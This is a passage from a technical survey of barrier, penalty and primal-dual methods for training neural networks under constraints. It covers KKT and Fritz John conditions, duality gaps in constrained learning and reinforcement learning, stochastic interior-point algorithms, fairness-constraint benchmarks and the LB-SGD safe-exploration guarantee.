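- Hinder and Ye (2018), in *A one-phase interior point method for nonconvex optimization*, choose the initial slack variables carefully and recompute them from the actual constraints after each step. Their solver failed on 9% of a set of standard test problems, compared with 16% for IPOPT.
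- Liu, Dai and Huang (2020), in *A primal-dual interior-point relaxation method with adaptively updating barrier for nonlinear programs*, drop the requirement that iterates stay in the interior.

These remedies prevent the stall, but they can't guarantee a feasible point. The one-phase method provably ends in one of three ways: it gets close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a local optimum, it gets close to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a local minimum of the constraint violation, or its iterates grow without limit. In the cubic example, stopping at x = 1 would be the second outcome.

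### KKT points, Fritz John points and constraint qualifications

Since the global optimum is out of reach in general, the theory aims for points that no small feasible move improves, to first order. A KKT point is a feasible x with multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0 and λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The point x = −1 in the two-interval example qualifies with λ = 3, because the loss has slope −6 there and the constraint function has slope 2.

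Some optima are not KKT points. Consider minimising x subject to −x³ ≤ 0, which is equivalent to x ≥ 0. The optimum is x = 0, where the constraint function has zero slope, so no multiplier can balance the loss's slope of 1. As μ goes to 0, the barrier minimiser x = 3μ approaches the optimum, but the multiplier estimate μ/x³ = 1/(27μ²) grows without limit.

The Fritz John conditions cover such cases by putting a multiplier t ≥ 0 on the loss as well:

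t∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, with t and the λᵢ not all zero.

The other KKT requirements stay the same. In the example, x = 0 is a Fritz John point with t = 0 and λ = 1. When t = 0, the loss drops out of the equation, so the conditions describe only the shape of the feasible set.

A constraint qualification is an assumption that rules this out. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz qualification requires a direction v in which every constraint that holds with equality gains slack at a positive rate, so ∇gᵢ(x) · v < 0 for each of them. Under this condition, every Fritz John point is a KKT point. The condition does not help find the global optimum. The point x = −1 satisfies it, because moving left gives the constraint slack, but still has a loss of 9. The condition is also awkward to assume for a network, because it must hold at the weights where training ends, and nobody knows those in advance.

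An algorithm can only meet these conditions approximately. Hinder and Ye define a μ-approximate Fritz John point as a feasible point where each multiplier times its slack is at most 2μ, and

‖∇f(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x)‖ ≤ μ(1 + Σᵢ λᵢ).

The tolerance on the right-hand side grows with the multipliers. If the multipliers grow without bound, as in the cubic case, a point may pass the test even though the gradient of the Lagrangian there is far from zero.

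### How many steps this takes

Hinder and Ye were the first to prove that, with non-convex constraints, the number of iterations a log barrier method needs grows at most polynomially in 1/μ. Each iteration solves a trust-region subproblem, which means minimising a quadratic approximation of the loss plus barrier within a ball around the current point. The ball shrinks as the multipliers grow, so steps near the boundary are short. The method reaches a μ-approximate Fritz John point after solving a number of subproblems proportional to μ^(−7/4).

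The theorem assumes a strictly feasible start, and first and second derivatives that change at a limited rate throughout the feasible set. The algorithm also has to know those limits. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, fail the smoothness assumption because the unit has a kink at zero. For smooth networks the limits exist on any bounded set of weights, but usable values are hard to obtain. The paper describes its algorithms as not practical.

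Dvurechensky and Staudigl (2024), in *Barrier Algorithms for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, allow a non-convex loss but require a convex feasible set, described by linear equations and a set with a known self-concordant barrier. Their ε-KKT point is a strictly interior point x̄ at which

∇f(x̄) · (x − x̄) ≥ −ε for every feasible x.

So the linear approximation to the loss at x̄ predicts no improvement larger than ε anywhere in the feasible set. If the loss were convex, its value at x̄ would be within ε of the minimum over that set. For a non-convex loss, the approximation may be badly wrong far from x̄, so no such bound follows.

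The paper's first-order method needs on the order of ε⁻² iterations. A second-order method, which also uses the loss's Hessian, needs about ε^(−3/2) and finds points that also satisfy a curvature condition. Ignoring constants, these counts are a million and about 32,000 at ε = 0.001, whereas the logarithm in the convex theory would be about 7. Both methods keep every iterate feasible by staying inside the Dikin ellipsoid, a region around the current point that is shaped by the barrier's Hessian and always lies within the convex set. The paper contains no experiments.

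This result does apply to some limits on networks. Requiring every weight to lie between −1 and 1 gives a convex set with a simple barrier, and the result holds however non-convex a smooth network's loss is. But a limit on what the network does, such as x² ≥ 1 in the two-layer example, generally gives a non-convex set of weights, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why the duality gap may be small anyway

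Alejandro Ribeiro, Luiz Chamon, Santiago Paternain and colleagues argue that much of this pessimism is unnecessary for learning problems. They study the smallest duality gap, the best feasible loss minus the best lower bound that any multipliers give. Convexity makes this gap zero (given a strictly feasible point), but other properties can too. The gap is zero even in the two-interval example, because λ = 0 gives a lower bound of 0, which equals the loss at x = 2, although the barrier method ends up with the wrong multiplier.

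To see where a gap comes from, suppose there are only two networks. Network A has a loss of 0 and a cost of 1, network B has a loss of 1 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.5. Only B is feasible, so the best loss is 1. The Lagrangian is 0.5λ for A and 1 − 0.5λ for B. The smaller of the two is highest at λ = 1, where it gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the loss, so the gap is 0.5. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin would achieve this bound on average and also meet the cost limit on average, so the gap is the extra loss from having to pick a single network.

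A sufficiently flexible network can imitate the coin. It can behave like A on some inputs and like B on the rest, with the inputs divided so that both the average loss and the average cost come out at 0.5. Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for classification if three conditions hold:

- The class of functions is decomposable, meaning that it contains every such splice of two of its members.
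- Within each category, no single input has positive probability, so that it is always possible to divide the inputs in the right proportions.
- Some function in the class is strictly feasible.

A network with finitely many weights can't produce every splice exactly. The theorem therefore includes a number ν, the largest average error with which the network approximates any function in the closed convex hull of its class (roughly, all averages of functions that the network can represent). Under further conditions, the best feasible loss differs from the lower bound computed on a sample by at most

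(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

Here M bounds how fast the losses change with the network's output, ζ is the sampling error, and Δ bounds the sum of the multipliers. If the losses lie between 0 and B and some network satisfies the constraints with a margin of ξ, then Δ is at most B/ξ.

The bound grows quickly as the margin shrinks. With B = M = 1 and ν = ζ = 0.01, a margin of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.22, while a margin of 0.01 gives 2.02, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. The multipliers may be much smaller than B/ξ, in which case the true gap is smaller too. A richer network has a smaller ν but typically needs more data to achieve the same ζ.

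The argument is simpler for constrained MDPs. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) assume only bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy. They describe each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in this measure, and the average of two policies' measures is also the measure of some policy. The problem is therefore a linear program in the occupation measure, although it is not convex in the policy itself.

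If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the strongest conclusion from the zero duality gap, which is that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers.

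The zero duality gap depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to do well in the worst case. The gap is then positive, and it returns to zero when the uncertainty is removed. This is a serious limitation for safety, where the goal is often robustness to an imperfect simulator.

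### Whether training finds the right weights

An algorithm has to minimise the Lagrangian to exploit a small duality gap. The method of Chamon and colleagues alternates between adjusting the multipliers and finding weights whose Lagrangian value is within ρ of the global minimum. They cite evidence that SGD often finds good local minima for deep networks, but there is no general proof that it gets within a small ρ of the global minimum. In practice, people update the weights and multipliers in turn without completing either optimisation, and Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees then no longer hold.

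Even a perfect minimiser would leave a problem known as primal recovery. With the two networks above, minimising the Lagrangian returns A whenever λ is below 1 and B whenever it is above 1. The multiplier hovers around 1, so the algorithm keeps switching between them. If it stops at the wrong moment, it returns A, whose cost is twice the limit. Chamon and colleagues prove that their method estimates the best loss accurately, but not that the last network is near-optimal or even approximately feasible. Their feasibility guarantee limits the average cost of a network drawn at random from all those the algorithm produced. In the example, about half the draws would break the limit.

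More recent work tries to remove the randomisation. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) uses the richness of the network to bound how far the algorithm's individual networks are from a solution. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, show when the difficulty disappears. The slope of the lower bound q(λ) at a given λ is the constraint value g of the network that minimises the Lagrangian there. If q has a smooth peak at a positive λ, its slope there is zero, so the minimiser meets the constraint exactly. At a sharp peak, as with A and B, the slopes on the two sides are the constraint values of different networks, and only their average is zero. Rahimi and colleagues prove that the violation that remains as data grows depends on one number that measures this effect. However, their results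 concern kernel methods (models with a simpler mathematical structure) and assume that the algorithm minimises the Lagrangian over those models.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) takes a more direct route to feasibility. It considers requirements on individual inputs and starts from a model that satisfies them on the training sample. With enough data relative to the complexity of the model class, such a model also satisfies them on most new inputs, even without convexity. Whether the model is close to the best one again depends on how rich the class is, and on whether the sampled problem was solved to global optimality.

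The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a constraint on its loss on images that an attacker had slightly altered. Ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and less than 15% under attack. The constrained classifier was much more robust, and more accurate on clean images than one trained only on altered images, although training could take two to five times as many passes through the data. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. When they dropped the constraint and continued training from the constrained weights, the network remained more robust than one trained from a random start. The starting point affected which minimum training found, as in the two-interval example.

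On the two-interval problem, the Lagrangian method finds a better solution than the barrier method. It starts with λ = 0, so in the first round it minimises (x − 2)² alone and reaches x = 2. The constraint holds there, so λ stays at zero. But if the method uses gradient descent with small steps, it passes through the forbidden gap on the way from −2 to 2. The barrier method with small steps never enters the gap, so it never gets past −1.

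## How are barriers fitted to stochastic gradient training?

The barrier method relies on a strictly feasible starting point, exact slacks and a line search that rejects bad steps. SGD training normally has none of these. Some researchers have changed the barrier so that it tolerates constraint violations. Others have kept the log barrier and found step-length rules that work without a line search.

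### Why the standard method fails

Random initial weights usually violate any demanding requirement on a network's outputs. Phase I could search for feasible weights, but Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Deep Networks* that this search is itself a constrained training problem, with the same difficulties as the original.

The barrier also conflicts with the theory of SGD because its gradient, which is the constraint's gradient multiplied by μ and divided by the slack, grows without limit near the boundary. Curtis, Jiang and Wang (2024), in *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization*, note that convergence proofs for many stochastic gradient methods need gradients that are bounded and change at a limited rate. The standard method also needs exact values that SGD never computes. Its line search compares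 losses, and its rule for lowering μ checks whether the gradient of the loss plus barrier is close to zero.

If the constraint is an average over data, each batch gives only an estimate of the slack. Suppose the true slack is 0.1, and half of all batches give an estimate of 0.05 while the other half give 0.15. The estimates are right on average, but the barrier force, which is μ divided by the slack, is 20μ for half the batches and 6.7μ for the rest. That averages 13.3μ instead of the correct 10μ. If the estimates are −0.1 and 0.3 instead, half the batches give a negative slack, whose logarithm is undefined. A primal-dual method avoids this bias because its term λg(x) is linear in g, so for a given λ the batch errors cancel on average.

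Newton steps are already impractical for a network with a million weights, and far more so for one with 7 billion. The larger network's Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up roughly 100 million terabytes at two bytes each, while its gradient fits into 14 gigabytes. For this reason, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, rule out methods that compute and store a Hessian.

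Interior-point training predates deep learning; Trafalis, Tutunji and Couellan published interior-point methods for networks with bounded weights in 1997. Bounds on the weights avoid two of the obstacles because it is easy to choose weights inside the bounds and to compute the slack exactly.

### A barrier that stays finite

Kervadec and colleagues keep the log barrier as long as the slack is at least μ², and continue it from there along its tangent. At a slack of μ², the log barrier has the value −μ log(μ²) and the slope μ/μ² = 1/μ. For a constraint value z = g(x), the relaxed barrier is therefore

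−μ log(−z) if z ≤ −μ², and

z/μ − μ log(μ²) + μ if z > −μ².

The second expression is finite for every z, so training can start from any weights. As μ falls, the straight part gets steeper and begins closer to the boundary.

As with the ordinary barrier, the slope serves as the Lagrange multiplier, so λ is μ divided by the slack when the slack is at least μ², and 1/μ otherwise. The multiplier is implicit because the algorithm never stores or updates it. If the problem is convex and x minimises the loss plus the relaxed barriers, the duality gap is the sum of each multiplier times its slack. Each product is μ when the slack is at least μ², slack/μ (at most μ) when the slack is between 0 and μ², and negative when the constraint is violated. The gap for m constraints is therefore at most mμ, as before.

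This bound certifies a solution only if x is feasible. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose losses and constraints aren't convex. The bound can also be loose, because m counts every constraint on every training image. With six constraints on each of 1,000 images, mμ is 1,200 at μ = 0.2.

The relaxed barrier is finite everywhere, but its slope never exceeds 1/μ, so its minimiser can violate the constraint. In the running example of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, setting μ = 1 makes the relaxed barrier linear for all x below 2. The sum to minimise there is x² + (1 − x) plus a constant, and its minimum is at x = 0.5, which is infeasible. The ordinary log barrier gave x = 1.366. With μ = 0.1, both barriers have the same minimiser, x = 1.048. The relaxed barrier's minimiser violates the constraint when μ is above 0.5, the value at which the maximum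 slope 1/μ equals 2, the constraint's multiplier at the optimum.

Increasing the violation reduces the sum of the loss and the relaxed barrier if the loss falls by more than 1/μ per unit of violation. Suppose that the loss is never negative, and that some network with loss F satisfies a single constraint with a slack of at least μ². Then the violation at the global minimum of the sum is less than μF, because a larger violation would raise the barrier by more than F, compared with that network, while the loss can fall by at most F. SGD may not find the global minimum, so this doesn't bound the violation of a trained network.

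The paper describes its function as twice differentiable, but at the join it is differentiable only once. The second derivative there is μ/(μ²)² = 1/μ³ on the logarithmic side and zero on the straight side. When μ = 0.1, it drops from 1,000 to 0. SGD doesn't use second derivatives, but a Newton step near the join would depend heavily on which side it started from.

### Segmenting images with few labels

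Kervadec and colleagues tested the relaxed barrier on segmentation, in which a network classifies each pixel as inside or outside a target object. Labelling every pixel by hand is expensive, so they replaced most or all of the labels with constraints on the predicted region. They started with μ = 0.2 and divided it by 1.1 after each pass through the data, so the barrier's maximum slope rose from 5 to about 69,000 over 100 passes.

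The score was the Dice index, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect prediction scores 1.

The first task used 1,000 synthetic training images. Each image had two circles of equal size, and the target was the darker one. The network was trained without pixel labels. It had to keep the region's size within 10% of the true size and its centre within 20 pixels of the true centre, both horizontally and vertically. Neither constraint alone identifies the right circle. The relaxed barrier scored 0.945, a Lagrangian variant in which satisfied constraints contribute no gradient scored 0.798, and the standard Lagrangian method scored 0.005.

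The other two tasks used magnetic resonance scans of the prostate from 50 patients, ten of whom were held out for validation. With a few labelled dots inside the prostate and a size constraint, the relaxed barrier scored 0.823 and the Lagrangian variant 0.790. With only a box around the prostate, the constraints required the predicted region to cross every row and column of the box, stay inside it, and be no larger than it. Here the relaxed barrier scored 0.813, while a quadratic penalty and both Lagrangian methods scored 0.000. A network trained on full pixel labels scored 0.880.

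One constraint in the box task requires the predicted probabilities outside the box to sum to at most zero, but the network's probabilities are always positive. No weights satisfy this constraint exactly, so a pure log barrier would have no valid starting point. The relaxed barrier instead acts on this constraint as a linear penalty whose weight rises with every pass. Some of its advantage over the quadratic penalty may come from this linear shape and rising weight.

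The Lagrangian variant failed on the box task because it used one multiplier for each type of constraint across all images. This multiplier could only rise, so a single violating image raised it for the whole dataset. After 200 passes, the multiplier for the area outside the box averaged 350 million.

In each pass, Kervadec and colleagues also measured the share of constraints that held and the share of those that still held one pass later. The relaxed barrier did best on both. These results are empirical and have no proof behind them. The limits also came from the true region in each image, which a user without labels would have to estimate.

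### Methods that keep every iterate feasible

Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2024), in *A Stochastic-Gradient-based Interior-Point Algorithm for Solving Smooth Bound-Constrained Optimization Problems*, handle the simplest constraints, lower and upper bounds on each variable. They fix two sequences in advance, both falling towards zero: the barrier weights μₖ and a set of safety margins θₖ. Each iteration then takes four steps:

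1. Estimate the gradient of the loss from a batch, and add the exact gradient of the barrier.
2. Turn this into a search direction, with a separate scaling for each variable if desired.
3. Multiply the direction by a step size.
4. Shorten the step, if necessary, so that the new point is at least θₖ away from every bound.

The margin keeps the barrier's gradient finite, and the fixed sequence for μ removes the need to test whether each minimisation has finished. The last step relies only on the bounds, so every iterate is strictly feasible however bad the gradient estimate was. The convergence theory assumes a smooth loss and gradient errors within a known limit. According to Curtis and colleagues, the convergence argument for an earlier interior-point method for noisy gradients did not address a critical issue with the step sizes.

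Shortening the steps also introduces a bias. In the running example, take x = 1.05 and μ = 0.1. The loss gradient is 2.1 and the barrier's is −2, so an exact step of size 0.05 would move x slightly towards the boundary, to 1.045. Now add an error of +5 or −5 to the gradient with equal probability. An error of +5 would send x to 0.795, past the boundary at 1, so with a margin of 0.02 the method shortens the step and stops at 1.02. An error of −5 sends x to 1.295, and the method doesn't shorten that step. The average of the two results is 1.158, so the noise moves x away from the boundary on average, even though the errors average zero.

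For general inequality constraints, Curtis and colleagues control this bias by keeping the shortening factor within a narrow band, which is set in advance and narrows further as training continues. Steps in both directions then shrink by nearly the same factor. The method also uses a known limit on how fast the constraints' gradients change to calculate how far it can step before any slack falls below the margin. The whole segment between one iterate and the next must stay inside the feasible region, so the method can't jump across a forbidden gap as gradient descent with a long step could.

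The method needs exact constraint values and gradients, a strictly feasible start, and the same limits on smoothness and noise. It also makes a less standard assumption that, near the boundary, some direction always lowers the loss plus barrier and leads away from every nearby edge. This assumption fails for the region 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂², which narrows to a point at the origin. Close to that point the two edges almost face each other, so moving away from one means approaching the other.

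Under these assumptions, every iterate is strictly feasible. With probability 1, the gradient of loss plus barrier repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. If the iterates at which this happens converge to a point where the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, that point is a KKT point. The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not cover the last iterate. In one permitted schedule, μ falls as k^(−0.99) and the step size shrinks roughly as 1/k.

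A limit on the size of a layer's weights fits this method, at least for a network with smooth units. A limit on the average error over a dataset would require a pass through all the data at every step, and a limit on how often a robot falls has no exact value to compute. (LB-SGD, a log barrier method for safe reinforcement learning, works with estimated slacks.)

### Methods that allow violations on the way

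*A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (Fang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier to separate slack variables, as many solvers for non-convex problems do, so training can start from weights that violate the constraints. Each iteration minimises a quadratic model of the loss plus barrier, subject to linear approximations of the constraints, within a trust region of radius Δ. Each step can reduce a slack variable by at most a fixed fraction of its value, typically 90% or 99%, so it stays positive. The weights can still violate the constraints during training.

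The method accepts a step if the estimated improvement is a large enough fraction of the improvement its model predicted. It lowers μ only after a fresh gradient estimate indicates that the current barrier problem is nearly solved. Fang and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the error in the KKT conditions converges to zero along the iterations at which μ is lowered, and that every limit point of those iterates is a KKT point. The noise may have infinite variance, which the methods of Curtis and colleagues don't allow.

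Two of the theorem's requirements are demanding. The loss estimates must have errors no larger than a multiple of Δ², with a fixed probability. With ordinary averaging, the number of samples then grows as 1/Δ⁴, which is 10⁸ at Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that μ divided by the smallest slack variable stays bounded. This excludes the stall that Wächter and Biegler found, in which slack variables shrink towards zero far from any solution. Fang and colleagues tested the method on standard optimisation problems and logistic regression, not on deep networks.

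None of these three methods can work with a sample of the constraints, but *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization based on Adaptive Relaxed Barrier Functions* (Dimitrieski, Cao and Ebenbauer, 2025) describes one that can. Each step draws one term of the loss and one constraint at random, and follows the gradient of that term plus a relaxed barrier for that constraint. The barrier is logarithmic for a slack above δ and quadratic below that, where δ is also the barrier weight. This version really is twice differentiable. Its slope is 2 at the boundary and 2 + v/δ at a violation of v, so the slope grows without limit as the violation grows.

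The theorem assumes linear constraints and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. With suitable step sizes, the iterates converge with probability 1 to the minimiser for a small final δ. The iterates may violate constraints before they converge, and the limit may violate them slightly. Because the method averages the barriers over m constraints, a constraint with multiplier λ needs a barrier slope of mλ. If this slope exceeds 2, the limit violates the constraint by δ(mλ − 2). For 10,000 constraints, λ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the violation is about 0.0001.

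The method's main benefit is its speed when there are many constraints. In simulations with 50 unknowns, it usually took 40 to 80 seconds whether there were ten constraints or 7 million. Gradient descent on all the constraints was faster below about 10,000 constraints, but took 250 to 500 times as long at 7 million. Dimitrieski and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty instead of the barrier and got very similar results.

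### Tests on fairness constraints

Fairness requirements are a convenient test for constrained training because they produce many constraints that can only be evaluated on data. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, built from US census data, where a network makes a yes-or-no prediction about a person. A typical constraint keeps each group's average loss within δ of the mean over all groups. The software can define up to 5.7 billion groups by combining attributes such as sex and race.

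Bosák and colleagues surveyed existing algorithms and found none with guarantees for this setting. Most assume the constraints are known exactly, and only three handle inequality constraints known only through samples. All but one assume a smooth loss, which rules out networks with ReLU units. The benchmark therefore compares the algorithms under conditions their theorems don't cover. They report that SSL-ALM, a primal-dual method with an added penalty, performed best.

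Bosák and colleagues then developed the Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method to compete with it. For each constraint, they add the term λ · p · φ(g(x)/p) to the loss, where λ is an explicit multiplier and p sets how sharply the term bends. One choice of φ is

φ(t) = t + t²/2 for t ≥ −1/2, and −(1/4) log(−2t) − 3/8 for t < −1/2.

φ is logarithmic well inside the feasible region and quadratic near and beyond the boundary. Each iteration estimates the loss and constraints from a batch, then takes one step on the weights with SGD or Adam, a variant of SGD. The step also pulls the weights towards a running average of their earlier values. The method then multiplies λ by φ′(g(x)/p) and averages the result with the old λ. With p = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 for a violation of 0.05 and 0.5 for a slack of 0.05. Finally, the method adjusts p.

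Because φ curves upwards, batch noise raises the average of p · φ(g/p). For batches of B examples, the increase is at most the variance of g divided by 2Bp, which is 0.05 when the variance is 1, B = 100 and p = 0.1. The noise therefore tightens the constraints, so any weights that satisfy the noisy version on average also satisfy the original. Bosák and colleagues prove that training converges to points where the gradient condition holds for the noisy problem, but they don't prove that these points are feasible.

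They compared the method with SSL-ALM and others on census data and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). The constraints limited the difference in average loss between any two groups or categories to 0.1. The table gives the training loss, with the largest excess over that limit in brackets.

| Task | Constraints | Penalty-barrier | SSL-ALM | Adam without constraints |
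|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income | 30 | 0.350 (0.002) | 0.351 (0.000) | 0.305 (0.210) |
| Dutch census | 306 | 0.470 (0.006) | 0.478 (0.003) | 0.394 (0.497) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 0.016 (0.000) | 1.380 (0.000) | 0.161 (0.167) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,900 | 0.001 (0.000) | 4.577 (0.000) | 0.000 (0.000) |

On the census tasks the two constrained methods are nearly equal, and SSL-ALM satisfies the constraints slightly better. The large differences on the CIFAR-100 photographs are harder to interpret. Guessing all 100 categories with equal probability gives a loss of 4.605, so SSL-ALM had learned almost nothing, and it met the constraints because it did equally badly on every category. Adam does not enforce the constraints, but it met them because it fitted all the training images almost perfectly. The task therefore shows which methods can still learn under 9,900 constraints, but not which can enforce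 a constraint that unconstrained training would violate.

All these figures are for training data. Bosák and colleagues also averaged each constraint over five training runs before computing the excess, so the excess can be zero even if some of the five networks violated a constraint. They tried 360 settings for their method on the fairness tasks and 100 for SSL-ALM. The constraints increased training time modestly. With 9,900 of them, a pass through the data took 2.26 seconds, compared with 1.98 for SSL-ALM and 1.71 for plain Adam.

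### Penalties, multipliers and barriers compared

A plain penalty needs no feasible starting point and no multipliers, and it hardly slows training. Kervadec and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on segmentation and one on human poses, in which simple quadratic penalties beat Lagrangian methods. But because a satisfied constraint contributes no gradient, a step that repairs one constraint can break a competing one, and training may oscillate between them. Someone also has to choose the penalty's weight. Kliachkin and colleagues argue that the right weight may depend on the dataset, whereas users can directly state the limit they want, such as "at most 0.1 between groups".

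Three further experiments by Bosák and colleagues show how much the choice of weight can matter. They trained networks to solve equations from physics, with the boundary conditions as constraints and a limit of 0.0001 on the squared error at the boundary. On one equation, Adam with a fixed penalty exceeded the limit by 80 on average, and on another by 0.49. The penalty-barrier method exceeded it by at most 0.0002 on both. On the third, the Helmholtz equation, Adam with the penalty exceeded the limit by 0.0085 but solved the equation fairly well, with a loss of 0.15. The penalty-barrier method came within 0.0001 of the limit, but its loss was 4,010, so the network was useless as a solution to the equation.

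A primal-dual method sets the constraint weights automatically, and batch noise doesn't bias its constraint terms. Storing the multipliers takes little memory. Kervadec and colleagues calculate that four per image take 16 megabytes for a million images. Their Lagrangian methods slowed training by about 25%, because updating the multipliers took an extra pass through the data. The more serious drawback is that an explicit multiplier adjusts over many updates, whereas a barrier's implicit multiplier responds to the current slack at once. This faster response helps if the slack is accurate, but with small batches the barrier responds just as quickly to noise.

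The three families also overlap. With one setting of p, the penalty-barrier method reduces to an update similar to SSL-ALM's. Where a constraint is violated, the relaxed barrier of Kervadec and colleagues acts as a linear penalty, and the relaxed barrier of Dimitrieski and colleagues acts as a quadratic one.

They also share a failure that Bosák and colleagues demonstrate on a network with a single ReLU unit and two weights. If the unit's input is negative, its output is zero, and small changes to the weights affect neither the loss nor the constraint. Both gradients are zero, so the weights never change, however far they are from the feasible region. A stronger barrier doesn't help, because its gradient is a multiple of the constraint's gradient and is therefore also zero.

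## Can a barrier keep every policy tried during training safe?

When a robot learns by acting in the real world, every policy it tries has to be safe, but the only way to measure a policy's expected cost is to run it and average the results.

In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024) prove that the LB-SGD algorithm (log barriers with stochastic gradient descent) will, with high probability, satisfy the constraints at every point it visits, even if the loss and the constraints are not convex. This is the clearest positive theorem about barriers in learning, but the algorithm needs a lot of data, and the proof relies on several assumptions that are hard to check for a neural network.

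### One update of LB-SGD

The algorithm keeps the barrier weight μ fixed. At each update it runs the current policy n times and averages the results, which gives estimates of the loss gradient and of each constraint's value and gradient. It combines them into

ĝ = ∇f + μ Σᵢ ∇gᵢ / sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the slack of constraint i and everything on the right is an estimate.

Dividing by an estimated slack makes ĝ biased, and errors in the slack change ĝ more near the boundary. An error of e in a slack of s changes that constraint's term by roughly μe/s² times the length of the constraint's gradient. With μ = 0.01, a gradient of length 1 and an error of 0.01, the change is about 0.01 at a slack of 0.1 and about 0.25 at a slack of 0.02.

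To choose its step length, LB-SGD replaces the estimated slack ŝ with a lower confidence bound,

s = ŝ − (σ/√n) · √ln(1/δ),

where σ measures the noise in a single run and δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than this margin. Suppose there is one constraint, and the user wants 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. Then δ has to be about 1 in 300,000, and the square root of the logarithm is 3.55. With σ = 1 and 10,000 runs, an estimated slack of 0.1 counts as only 0.064.

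The step must then be short enough to preserve at least half of this slack. Let a be the constraint's slope in the direction of the step, and let M be its smoothness constant, which limits how fast its gradient can change. A step of length r raises the constraint by at most |a|r + Mr²/2. For each constraint, LB-SGD requires

r ≤ s / (2|a| + √(Ms)).

Substituting the largest allowed r into the previous expression gives a rise of at most s/2. The table shows the results for a slope and smoothness constant of 1. The last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce the confidence margin to half the slack, with σ = 1 and the same confidence as above.

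| Slack | Longest step | Slack left in the worst case | Runs per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 50 million |

The rule uses the absolute value of the slope, so it shortens steps away from the boundary as much as steps towards it. A policy very close to the boundary therefore needs many updates to move away from it.

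A second limit on the step length keeps the barrier's gradient from changing too much within one step. In the running example's earlier noisy step from x = 1.05, with μ = 0.1 and a gradient error of +5 or −5, the half-slack rule limits the move to 0.025, and the second limit reduces it to about 0.016. The next point is therefore 1.034 or 1.065, instead of 0.795 or 1.295 with a fixed step size of 0.05.

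### Why every policy stays feasible

The proof is by induction. The first policy is feasible by assumption. If the current policy is feasible and the confidence bounds hold, the next one keeps at least half the slack, so it is feasible too. The guarantee can fail only if some confidence bound is wrong.

Each update uses 2m + 1 estimates for m constraints: a value and a gradient for each constraint, and a gradient for the loss. By the union bound, the probability that any of them is wrong during T updates is at most (2m + 1)Tδ. Longer training requires only a slightly larger confidence margin, because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 updates to a million raises the factor from 3.55 to 4.42.

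The half-slack property also holds at every point along the step, so LB-SGD started at x = −2 in the earlier problem with two feasible intervals would stay in the left interval and end near x = −1.

Feasibility doesn't depend on a large n either. With few runs the margin is wide, and if the lower confidence bound on the slack falls to zero, no safe step exists. The algorithm then stops, and the policy stays safe but doesn't improve further.

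### How close to the boundary it can get

Keeping half the slack at every step is not enough for progress. Ten successive halvings would leave a thousandth of the original slack, and steps would become tiny. Usmanova and colleagues therefore prove that, with high probability, the slack never falls below cμ, where

c = ½ · (l / (4L(2m + 1)))^m.

Here L bounds the length of every gradient, and l measures how quickly the policy can gain slack when it is near the boundary. Since l can't exceed L, the best case is l = L, where c is 0.042 for one constraint, 0.00125 for two and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for ten.

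The exponent m comes from how the proof handles several constraints at once. It shows that, near the boundary, the product of the small slacks doesn't decrease, but one of them may still shrink while another grows. Each additional constraint with a small slack allows the smallest slack to shrink by another factor.

This is a worst case during training, and the guaranteed slack is much larger at the points where training should end. Ni and Kamgarpour, who apply LB-SGD to constrained MDPs, show that at any point where the barrier objective has zero gradient, the slack is at least μl/(mL) for small μ. With ten constraints and l = L, this lower bound is a tenth of μ.

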